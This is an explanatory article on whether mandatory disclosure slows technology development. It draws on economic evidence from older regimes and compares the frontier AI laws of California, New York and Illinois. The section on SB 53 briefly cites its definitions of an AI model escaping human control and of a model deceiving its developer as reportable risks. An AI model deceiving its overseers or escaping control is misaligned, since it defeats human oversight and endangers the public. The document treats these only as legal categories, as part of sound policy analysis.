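# How mandatory disclosure affects the pace of technology development, and what this implies for frontier AI

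## What disclosure mandates require and how their effects are measured

A disclosure mandate is a legal duty to give specified information to the public or a regulator. Governments have imposed such duties on company finances, clinical trials, inventions, industrial chemicals and the handling of personal data, usually to protect investors, patients or consumers. These duties can also affect how fast firms develop new technology. Preparing the information takes money and staff time, and competitors may learn from what a firm publishes, which can help them but discourage the firm that did the original work. Economists have measured these side effects in several industries, with different results.

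Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois enacted laws that require developers of the most capable general artificial intelligence (AI) models to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The federal government has opposed state rules on frontier AI out of concern about "overregulation and its chilling effects on AI development", according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of such laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends California's law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks that later policy can draw on. People also disagree about whether slower development would be harmful or beneficial. How much disclosure mandates slow development, if at all, is a separate empirical question, and older mandates are the main source of evidence on it.

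### Publication, reporting and conduct

Laws called transparency laws usually combine several kinds of obligation. A publication duty requires a firm to publish information that anyone, including competitors, can read. A reporting duty requires a firm to send information to a public authority, which may keep it confidential. Both are disclosure mandates. A conduct rule instead requires a firm to do something or refrain from it, such as running a safety test, obtaining a customer's consent or no longer selling a substance.

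These duties affect the pace of development in different ways. Publication can give rivals useful knowledge. Confidential reporting takes staff time, but rivals learn little from it unless the authority releases the material. A conduct rule can delay a product even if the firm shares no information. A study of a law that contains all of these duties measures their combined effect, so attributing that effect to disclosure requires further argument.

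The line between disclosure duties and conduct rules is not always clear. A firm that must publish test results it does not yet have must first run the tests. A law that requires a firm to publish a plan also regulates conduct if it obliges the firm to follow the plan, as California's AI law does.

### The older regimes

Some of the regimes that economists have studied require almost nothing except disclosure. In the European Union, most limited companies, including privately owned ones, must file annual accounts in a public register, though the smallest may file less detail. In the United States, it is mainly companies with publicly traded securities that must publish accounts.

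Patent law changed in a similarly narrow way. Until 2000, the US patent office kept applications secret until it granted a patent. Under the American Inventors Protection Act of 1999, it now publishes most applications 18 months after filing, whether or not it grants a patent.

A 2007 US law requires sponsors of most drug trials after the earliest phase to register them on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and to post summary results there, generally within a year of the trial's main completion date. Rules that took effect in 2017 extended the requirement to post results to trials of products that regulators have not approved.

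Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, releases oil and gas by forcing fluid into rock at high pressure. In 2010, US states began requiring well operators to list the chemicals in that fluid, though operators can often withhold an ingredient by claiming it as a trade secret.

Two European laws mix disclosure requirements with conduct rules much more. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires organisations to tell people how they use personal data and to notify regulators of serious breaches within 72 hours. It also contains many conduct rules. For example, organisations must have a legal basis for every use of personal data and must erase data on request in certain cases.

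Since 2007, REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, has required manufacturers and importers to register substances they make or import in quantities of a tonne or more a year. They must submit data on the substances' hazards, which often requires new tests, and the European Chemicals Agency publishes much of this data. REACH also lets the EU restrict or ban substances.

### What counts as pace

The pace of development is how fast firms produce new technology. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they instead measure the number of projects started, the time projects take to finish, research spending, patents, product releases and the entry of new firms.

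Each proxy is an imperfect measure of the pace of development. Research spending measures effort rather than results. Patent counts include only the inventions that firms chose to patent, and a mandate may change that choice. A firm that must reveal a process anyway may decide to patent it, while a firm whose application would now be published early may prefer secrecy. Either decision changes the patent count without changing the amount of invention. Firm entry can fall while established firms release as many products as before.

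Different measures can also give opposite results for the same law. In a hypothetical industry, firms start 20 projects a year and 4 succeed. A new law makes them publish their failures, so they stop pursuing ideas that a rival has already shown don't work. They now start 15 projects a year, and 4 still succeed. A researcher who counts project starts would find a slowdown, because they have fallen by a quarter, but the number of successful products is unchanged and the success rate has risen from 20% to about 27%.

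The choice matters for AI because a developer can finish a model and use it internally for months before releasing it. Release dates can therefore diverge from the rate of technical progress, and a duty that applies at release may change those dates without affecting the research.

### Difference-in-differences

Most studies in this field estimate a mandate's effect using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group covered by a rule with the change in a similar group outside it. This is an approximation, because nobody can observe the same firms in the same years without the mandate.

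Suppose a law obliges the large firms in an industry to publish details of their research and exempts the small ones. In the year before the law the covered firms run 40 projects, and so do the exempt firms. In the year after, the covered firms run 34 and the exempt firms 38. The covered firms have lost 6 projects, but the exempt firms lost 2 without any new duty, so something else was pulling the whole industry down. The estimated effect of the law is the difference between the two changes:

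(34 − 40) − (38 − 40) = −6 − (−2) = −4

The calculation assumes that, without the law, the covered firms would also have lost 2 projects. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. Researchers usually check whether the two groups followed similar trends in the years before the law. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but it still cannot be proved, because the groups could have diverged later even without the law.

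The estimate will be wrong if another event affects only one group at about the same time as the law. A recession that affects both groups equally cancels out in the subtraction, but if a tax credit for large firms ended at that time, the calculation would attribute its effect to the law. Often the other event is the rest of the same statute taking effect. If large firms had to start publishing and start obtaining consent from customers on the same day, the −4 would be the combined effect of both duties, and no change to the calculation could separate them.

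Spillovers to the comparison group cause a subtler error. A spillover is the benefit that other firms get from knowledge they did not pay to produce. In a variant of the example, both groups would have fallen from 40 projects to 36 without the law. The law causes the covered firms to run 2 fewer, leaving them at 34. The exempt firms read what the covered firms publish and start 2 more projects as a result, leaving them at 38. The observed numbers and the estimate of −4 are the same as before, but the law has reduced the covered firms' projects by only 2, and the industry total is 72 with or without it. A shift of projects between firms therefore looks like a loss. This weakness matters more for disclosure mandates than for most rules, because helping other firms learn is one of the main effects publication might have.

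### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which emphasizes disclosure, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. A stricter bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to CSIS, legislators added a requirement to retain outside evaluators to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the bill passed.

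The statute, whose text appears in the AI-law database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training run and later modifications such as fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers. Those below the revenue threshold would make a poor comparison group for a difference-in-differences study, because few companies train models at this scale and they compete closely enough that spillovers are likely.

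A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

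A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, a document describing how it assesses and limits these risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the mitigations it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters) and the risks from using models inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

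Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, notes that neither law requires any specific test. The developer decides how strict its framework is, and the state can penalise it for breaking its own promises. The laws therefore combine a duty to publish with a rule of conduct that the developer writes for itself. If SB 53 slowed a developer, one would need to determine whether the cause was publishing the framework or having to follow it.

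The transparency report is closer to a pure publication duty. Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish one before or when it makes a new or substantially modified model available to others. Smaller developers need to include only the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use and contact details. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps they took under the framework. A system card or model card, the technical description that many developers already publish with a new model, satisfies the requirement if it includes this information.

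Other information goes only to the state. A frontier developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Critical safety incidents include injury or death following the theft of model weights or a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. They also include a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke deception. Large developers also send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. These filings are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the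 Office will publish an anonymous, aggregated yearly report on incidents, so rivals should learn little from this part of the Act.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The trade secret exemption matters for any forecast based on older regimes because it lets developers withhold the details competitors most want.

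Only the state's attorney general can seek the Act's civil penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation and apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that does not publish its transparency report breaks the law but does not face that penalty. The Act also protects employees who report dangers, which is a conduct rule not directly connected to publishing.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

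New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 use California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, and almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. They require the same two basic documents, a framework and a transparency report, and allow similar redactions. They differ from California's law, and from each other, mainly in deadlines, oversight and penalties.

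| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025; final version March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties 1 January 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
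| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Employee whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In New York the 72 hours begin when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, according to the final text of the law, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). A developer may therefore have to report while it is still investigating. Gluck notes that New York's Act, unlike California's, covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state and exempts universities engaged in academic research. The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that a new office in the state's Department of Financial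 Services can make further rules, so the duties may grow without a new statute.

In both states, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current registration filing that lists its ownership and contacts. It must also pay a share of the programme's running costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The filing requirement is a disclosure mandate, but the ban on operating without a filing is a conduct rule that could in principle stop a model altogether.

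Illinois goes furthest. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the framework and transparency requirements. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, subject to security precautions such as review on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Because the law regulates conduct as well as publication, by requiring developers to hire the auditor and open their files, a researcher who later compares Illinois with California will mostly be measuring the effect of the audit. The bill passed 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

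The EU's AI Act of 2024 places binding duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, published in July 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. CSIS finds that the European regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, than any of the state laws. The deadline for reporting an incident depends on how severe the incident is.

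The more important difference for the pace of development is who reads the documents. Developers that sign the Code's safety and security chapter send their framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, and they publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. They also commit to evaluating models and mitigating risks. The European arrangement therefore consists mainly of conduct commitments and confidential reporting, with little publication. From August 2026, the AI Act lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

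### Legal status in December 2026

Of the three state laws, only California's is in force. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that developers could begin to register in New York on 10 November, and a week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's registration and incident-reporting duties begin on the same day as New York's law.

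A federal law could override all three laws under the doctrine of preemption, which applies when a state law conflicts with a valid federal law or when Congress has chosen to displace it. A clause in SB 53 acknowledges this. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini found in July 2026 that the federal government had not challenged either SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The firm thought the Illinois law was more exposed to a challenge because it requires audits.

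The most developed proposal in Congress is a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. For three years, it would suspend state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that the draft also adopts many of the states' safety provisions, so if it passed, much of the disclosure duty would move to federal law and developers would face similar requirements. Congress has not enacted it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differing state laws to remain after November's midterm elections, though she thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard.

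## The case that disclosure mandates slow development

Economists and industry groups who expect disclosure mandates to slow development give three reasons. Publication can reduce what a firm earns from its research, compliance costs can keep small firms out of a market, and a firm may postpone its own experiments if it expects to read a rival's results.

### Proprietary cost

A proprietary cost is the profit a firm loses because rivals, customers or suppliers use what it disclosed. The theory starts from the economist Kenneth Arrow's point, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), that research produces information, which other people can easily reuse. Arrow gave the example of elaborate tests showing that a metal resists high heat. Other firms can use the metal without repeating the tests, and other inventors learn which chemically related metals to try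 next. The firm that paid for the tests collects only part of their value, so it will turn down some research that would have benefited society. Arrow concluded that private firms invest too little in research, especially basic research, which is useful mainly as an input to further research.

A disclosure mandate can slow development by making imitation easier, which leaves some projects unprofitable. Suppose a project costs $6 million and would earn $10 million if the firm kept its method secret. If the firm has to publish the method and imitators take half the earnings, the project loses $1 million, so the firm never starts it and the imitators have nothing to copy. A project that would have earned $20 million still goes ahead, so the size of the slowdown depends on how many projects were close to breaking even.

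Even non-technical disclosures, such as a company's accounts, may reveal that one line of business is unusually profitable, which attracts competitors and helps customers bargain for lower prices.

Arrow did not favour secrecy, however, because he thought that restricting the flow of information makes research less efficient and so reduces how much of it is done. His analysis supports the claim that publication weakens the incentive to invest, but it does not establish that publication reduces total invention.

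Later theory is similarly ambiguous. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of Financial Disclosure on Firm Innovation*, Tilburg University economist Lucas Mahieux describes a model in which two firms each choose between an old production method and a new one whose chance of success is unknown but the same for both. Mandatory disclosure can produce too little innovation, because each firm would rather learn from the other's attempt. Without disclosure there can be too much, because neither firm learns from the other's failures. If managers care about their short-term share price, a mandate may also lead them to keep the old method to avoid reporting a bad first result, whereas under voluntary disclosure they could have tried the new one and concealed a failure.

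### Fixed compliance cost

A fixed compliance cost is an expense of obeying a rule that is the same for small and large firms. If a set of reports costs $2 million a year to prepare, that is 0.2% of revenue for a firm with $1 billion in sales and 20% for a firm with $10 million. The expense may deter an entrepreneur from starting the smaller firm.

Fewer entrants can also weaken established firms' incentive to innovate. Arrow showed that a monopolist gains less from an invention than does an inventor who can license it to a competitive industry, because the invention would partly replace profits the monopolist already earns. By this reasoning, a rule that protects established firms from competition could slow their innovation even if they can easily afford to comply.

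The cost of complying with a mandate can slow development even if nobody reads the information. A confidential filing or a conduct rule that costs $2 million has the same effect in this respect as a publication duty that costs as much. The think tank ITIF cites an estimate that the GDPR cut the entry of new apps on Google's app store by 47%, but that figure reflects the law's conduct rules as well as its disclosure duties.

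### Strategic waiting

Strategic waiting means delaying a costly experiment to learn from a rival's published result. Economists have studied it in oil exploration, where a neighbour's well can show whether drilling is worthwhile. Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues apply the idea to clinical trials in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, using a model with two firms and two periods.

In the first period, both firms decide at the same time whether to run a trial. A firm that runs one cannot run another. A firm that waits can decide again in the second period, when it may have seen its rival's result. The model uses these quantities:

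| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that a trial succeeds | 0.3 |
| π | Prize: what a firm earns from a success | 10 |
| c | Cost of a trial | 2 |
| ρ | Probability that the two firms' results are certain to match; otherwise they are independent | 0.6 |
| α | Probability that a waiting firm sees its rival's result | Varies |
| δ | Value today of earning 1 in the second period | 0.8 |
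| λ | Fraction of the prize each firm keeps if both succeed | 1 (no competition) |

A firm that invests immediately expects to earn pπ − c = 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1.

Suppose its rival invests first and the firm waits. If it sees the rival succeed, it revises its own chance of success upwards:

ρ + (1 − ρ)p = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72

If the firm sees its rival succeed, its trial has an expected profit of 0.72 × 10 − 2 = 5.2. If it sees the rival fail, its own chance of success falls to (1 − ρ)p = 0.12. A trial would then lose 0.8 on average, so the firm abandons the project. If it sees no result, it runs the trial and expects to earn 1, as before.

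The rival succeeds 30% of the time, so a firm that is sure to see the result expects 0.3 × 5.2 = 1.56 in the second period. A firm that sees it with probability α expects 1.56α + (1 − α), or 1 + 0.56α. The value of waiting, discounted to the first period, is therefore:

0.8 × (1 + 0.56α)

This is 0.8 without disclosure, so the firm does better by investing at once, but it rises to about 1.25 with certain disclosure, which makes waiting better. The two choices are equally good when α is about 0.45, so a mandate delays investment in this example only if it raises α past that point. An increase from 0.4 to 0.6 would therefore cause a delay, but an increase from 0.2 to 0.4 would not.

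A firm gains from waiting only if the other invests first. If both wait, neither learns anything and each only delays a profit of 1. The model therefore has equilibria in which one firm invests and the other waits, and another in which each firm chooses at random. In the random equilibrium, each firm invests early with probability 0.45 when disclosure is certain (α = 1), so both wait about 31% of the time. When α is 0.5, each invests early with probability 0.89, and both wait only about 1% of the time.

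The delay also changes how many projects succeed. If both firms invest at the same time, they run 2 trials and expect 0.6 successes. If disclosure is certain and one firm waits for the other's result, they run 1.3 trials on average and expect about 0.52 successes, because the second firm gives up after its rival fails, even though its own trial would still have had a 12% chance of success. Success per trial rises from 30% to about 40%, but patients get slightly fewer treatments, and some of them later.

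Cunningham and colleagues use this trade-off to show that full disclosure can make society worse off than no disclosure. In the example, the firms' combined expected profit rises from 2 to about 2.25 when one of them waits. Consumers lose more than the firms gain if each success is worth more than about 1.95 to consumers, a fifth of its value to the firm.

The example counts the prize once, as Cunningham and colleagues do when they compare welfare. But in their proof that firms may wait, they also give the firm that invests first a second payoff in the later period, worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 here. Investing first would then be worth 3.4, compared with 1.25 for waiting. Waiting would never be the better choice, whatever values the model used, because a firm that waits collects at most one payoff. The model therefore predicts delay only if being first brings little extra profit, which is a strong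 assumption in a market where early products win lasting customers.

Competition for the same customers gives firms a second reason to wait. Suppose the two results are unrelated (ρ = 0), so a firm learns nothing about its own chances from its rival, and competition leaves both firms with no earnings if both succeed (λ = 0). A firm that invests at the same time as its rival collects the prize only if it succeeds and the rival fails, so it expects 0.3 × 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 0.1. If disclosure is certain, a firm that waits can choose to run its trial only if the rival has failed, which is worth 0.8 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.56.

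Here the firm waits to find out whether the market is still open. A rival's success discourages the follower, whereas in the first example it encouraged the follower by showing that the approach works. Both effects could occur at once if two drugs work in the same way and treat the same disease.

### Opponents of AI disclosure laws

The strongest predictions of a slowdown in AI concerned SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, told legislators that the bill would "limit competition and slow innovation" (*CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE*, 2024). A coalition that included the International Center for Law & Economics warned that it "could slow down progress", according to Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. *California's Gift to Big Tech*, by the conservative think tank Heritage Foundation, described "insurmountable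 barriers to entry" that would entrench a few large companies.

These objections were mostly about rules on developers' conduct. SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required developers to hire auditors and to take safety measures before training, and a first violation that caused harm could have brought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The predictions are therefore weak evidence of what publication alone would do.

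SB 53 was much narrower, and its opponents made narrower complaints. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, CCIA and TechNet, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. Their joint letter appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They argued that exempting trade secrets from disclosure would protect developers better than making them justify each redaction. They feared that hackers or foreign adversaries could obtain the confidential summaries of internal risks, and they objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". They also wanted the bill to exclude models that unaffiliated companies had substantially modified, warning that otherwise "accountability will be muddled and innovation chilled".

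The argument about trade secrets is based on proprietary cost. The objection to fines concerns enforcement, and the one about modified models concerns how far a developer's responsibility extends, so neither depends on rivals learning anything.

Opponents disagree about how disclosure laws should treat small developers. The investor Anjney Midha argued in a16z's *SB 1047 what you need to know with anjney midha* that a threshold of 10^26 operations would soon cover many more models as computing improved, which would "really hurt startups and burden small developers". To reduce that burden, legislators added a revenue threshold to SB 53 in July 2025 and later raised it from $100 million to $500 million. The three associations then criticised the threshold for exempting small developers whose models might be just as dangerous. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with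 an influential model.

The clearest statement of the fixed-cost argument is the digital rights group EFF's objection to another California bill, A.B. 412, which would require developers to disclose copyrighted material in their training data. EFF wrote that large companies can hire lawyers and compliance staff, while small developers are "more likely to shut down, sell out, or never enter the field". However, A.B. 412 lacks SB 53's exemption for smaller companies.

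The AI Alliance, which represents open-source developers, said an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act "risks bottlenecking progress and driving AI talent and investment elsewhere". It mainly objected to liability for uses that developers cannot control. Anthropic was the only frontier developer among SB 53's registered supporters, but its co-founder Jack Clark called the New York bill "overly broad/unclear in some of its key definitions", according to Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*.

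Since New York aligned its law with California's, critics have focused more on the number of state laws than on any one of them. The American Innovators Network's *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* welcomed the amendments on behalf of startups but warned of a "growing patchwork of state-by-state AI regulations". *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from the investment firm a16z, argued that startups have "the fewest options to avoid these burdens" because they cannot easily withhold a product from individual states.

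The patchwork of state laws has so far been milder than critics feared. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found in February that developers did not yet face a substantial additional burden, because New York had copied much of California's text. Illinois's audit requirement, enacted in July, departs further from California's law.

### What the view predicts

If proprietary cost is the main mechanism, firms that must publish should cut research spending, and the cuts should be largest where rivals can easily use the information. Confidential reporting and publication that leaves out trade secrets should both have little effect. The European accounting rules are a good test because they require publication and little else.

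Fixed compliance costs should reduce entry and burden the smallest covered firms most, whether or not anyone else sees the filings. Firms might also stay just below a size threshold to avoid having to disclose. Under SB 53, the costs would most affect developers with revenue slightly above $500 million and barely affect the largest.

If firms wait strategically, their projects should start later and take longer, especially when a rival is about to report on a similar project. Cunningham and colleagues report this pattern for drug trials after 2017. Firms with nothing to publish should slow down too, because they also benefit from waiting for what their rivals must publish. A difference-in-differences study that used such firms as its comparison group would therefore underestimate the slowdown. By the same reasoning, frontier AI developers would postpone expensive training runs until they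 had read a rival's transparency report, but only if the report contained information about whether the rival's approach works and that information was worth the delay.

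## The case that disclosure mandates leave the pace intact or raise it

Other scholars, and many supporters of AI legislation, argue that a disclosure mandate need not slow development and may speed it up. Published results can stop firms from repeating each other's failures. Investors and customers may spend more when they have reliable information, and safety requirements may lead firms to invent safer products.

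### Duplicated effort

Firms have little reason to announce failed experiments, so their rivals may repeat them. Suppose five firms each plan to spend $10 million on the same approach, which cannot work. If the first firm has to publish its failure before the others start, the other four save a total of $40 million.

That money would pay for four different approaches, so the industry would still run five projects on the same budget. If each of the four had an independent 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. Arrow had this kind of inefficiency in mind when he objected to secrecy.

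The saving depends on how much the other firms have already spent when the first result appears. If all five firms start at about the same time, and each of the other four has spent $6 million by then, publication saves only $16 million. The others could hold back until they see the result, but that is the strategic waiting that critics of mandates predict.

A published failure can also mislead other firms, because the first firm may have had a workable idea and carried it out badly. If each of the other four had an independent 10% chance of succeeding where it failed, the chance that at least one would succeed was about 34%. Publication might persuade all four to give up, which would be a loss if they had no better idea to fund instead.

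A more basic difficulty for frontier AI is that the new state laws do not require developers to publish their failures. SB 53's transparency reports cover released models, so a developer need not include a training method it tried and abandoned.

### Cheaper funding

Investors who cannot tell good projects from bad ones refuse to invest or demand a higher return, which raises a firm's cost of capital. A disclosure mandate that informs them could therefore increase the money available for research.

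Suppose two firms each need $10 million. One firm's project will be worth $16 million and the other's $2 million, but investors don't know which is which. The average value is $9 million, so investors fund neither. If both firms have to publish information that reveals the difference, investors fund the better project.

Disclosure can also reduce the number of projects. If the weaker project were worth $8 million, the average would be $12 million, and without disclosure investors would fund both firms in return for about 83% of each project. With disclosure, the stronger firm could raise its $10 million by giving up only 62.5%, and the weaker firm would get nothing. One project would start instead of two, but the lost project would have cost more than it was worth.

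The main objection is that a firm with a good project does not need a law to make it inform investors, because it can show them its results under a confidentiality agreement that keeps the information from competitors. A mandate therefore helps mainly when investors would not believe a voluntary statement, or when they are too small and scattered to negotiate private access. Shareholders in listed companies are often in that position, but venture capital funds and large technology companies usually are not, because they can ask for whatever they want to see before investing.

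In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, cites evidence from the "regulatory sandbox" run by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, in which firms test new financial products under the regulator's supervision. Participating firms raised 15% more funding and were 50% more likely to raise capital. However, the sandbox is not a disclosure mandate. It combines supervised testing with close contact with the regulator. The results suggest that investors value a regulator's attention, but they do not show that publication lowers the cost of capital.

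Abiri also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main catalyst for market growth. The survey question was about digital assets, but Abiri presents the result as early evidence about AI regulation.

### Trust and demand

Customers may avoid a product if they cannot judge whether it is safe. If a common disclosure rule reassures them, firms can expect higher sales, which makes more research worth paying for.

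*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, illustrates this argument with nonprescription medicines. Manufacturers know what standards they must meet, and customers trust the products enough to buy them. AI developers may have more doubters to win over. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians cited in the report, 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI, while 38% were optimistic or excited. The report adds that developers with sound, independently verified safety practices would reduce their risk of lawsuits by making those practices public.

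In the medicines example, manufacturers must meet quality standards as well as print accurate labels, so customers' confidence could come from either requirement. The report's comparison with seat belts has the same problem. The US government required seat belts in new cars from 1968 without making American carmakers less competitive, but this was a rule about how to build cars rather than a disclosure requirement.

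The report's history of tobacco is closer to a pure disclosure case, and it suggests the opposite effect. Cigarette companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research but publicly cast doubt on them. Bommasani and colleagues argue that stronger warnings would have changed smoking behaviour more. Honest disclosure would therefore have reduced sales, as it should for a harmful product. Disclosure increases demand only when the information is favourable and customers believe it.

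Bommasani and colleagues accept that transparency alone is not enough and call for independent verification. A conduct rule, such as Illinois's audit requirement, may therefore be the part of a law most likely to build trust.

Common rules could also save time. Abiri reports that IBM cut the time it needed to clear data from other companies by 58% after adopting a shared standard for recording where data came from. He also notes that the US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 months after reforms that began in 1992. Neither example tests whether work goes faster with a disclosure mandate than without one, because IBM used the standard within its own governance programme and the drug figures compare a slow approval process with a faster one.

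### The Porter hypothesis

The business scholar Michael Porter argued that a well-designed regulation can prompt inventions that offset some or all of the cost of complying with it. Suppose a safety rule costs a firm $5 million and leads it to redesign its product. If the new design brings in $3 million, the firm is still $2 million worse off, but if it brings in $7 million, the firm gains $2 million from the rule. Porter claimed only that a net gain is possible, though the Porter hypothesis is often quoted as if net gains were normal.

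According to *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (Bradford 2024), the first firm to develop a technology that meets a new rule may capture the market, and new companies may enter with products designed around the rule. The net effect on innovation depends on whether this incentive outweighs the cost of compliance. Strict rules tend to produce more radical inventions, because firms can satisfy lenient ones with small adjustments. The effect is often negative at first and positive later.

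A sceptic would ask why a profit-seeking firm had not already spent $5 million on an improvement worth $7 million. Perhaps its managers overlooked it, or it is profitable only if competitors have to meet the same standard. These explanations are plausible in some industries, but anyone who relies on the hypothesis has to show that one of them applies.

A rule that does not pay for itself may still change what firms invent. Bradford uses the legal scholar Richard Stewart's distinction between market innovation, which a firm can sell, and social innovation, such as cleaner air, which benefits people who do not pay for it. A safety rule might reduce market innovation and increase social innovation. Whether that counts as slower development depends on what a researcher measures.

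Most of the evidence comes from environmental conduct rules. Abiri credits California's zero-emission vehicle mandate with starting the boom in electric cars. He also writes that a meta-analysis of 58 studies confirms that environmental regulation drives innovation, but in a footnote he describes the result as higher productivity under strict but flexible rules, which can happen without new inventions.

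A disclosure mandate pushes firms less strongly because they can comply by publishing unflattering facts about an unchanged product. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that publication could still improve safety through a "race to the top", in which developers that fall behind attract scrutiny because outsiders can see and verify each company's precautions. This requires readers who understand the documents and act on them. REACH is a closer test than emissions rules because it combines hazard reporting with restrictions.

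### Europe's technology gap

Critics of regulation often point to Europe. At an AI summit in early 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told the EU that it was "late to the race" because of its digital rules, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025). Bradford accepts that the gap is large. European companies account for less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest digital platforms, while American companies account for 73%. But she thinks it is too simple to blame regulation, and she names four other causes:

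- Europe's digital market remains fragmented, which makes it hard for a company to expand across the EU.
- Its capital markets are less developed, so growing companies have trouble raising money.
- Harsh bankruptcy laws discourage entrepreneurs from taking risks.
- The EU lacks an active immigration policy for attracting technical talent from abroad.

Bradford acknowledges that complying with regulation costs money, and says that these costs weigh more heavily on small firms. She cites an estimate that America's Fortune 500 companies had spent $7.8 billion on GDPR compliance by May 2018, about $16 million each. Other scholars disagree with her about the overall effect. Tal Zarsky, whose work she discusses, sees an "inescapable linkage" between strict privacy law and weaker innovation in information technology.

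Europe and America differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to settle this dispute. Bradford's four causes make the gap poor evidence against regulation, but they do not rule out an effect from regulation. The argument is mostly about conduct rules, such as limits on using personal data. If those rules did little harm, publication duties that cost less to obey should do even less, unless the harm comes from competitors reading what firms publish.

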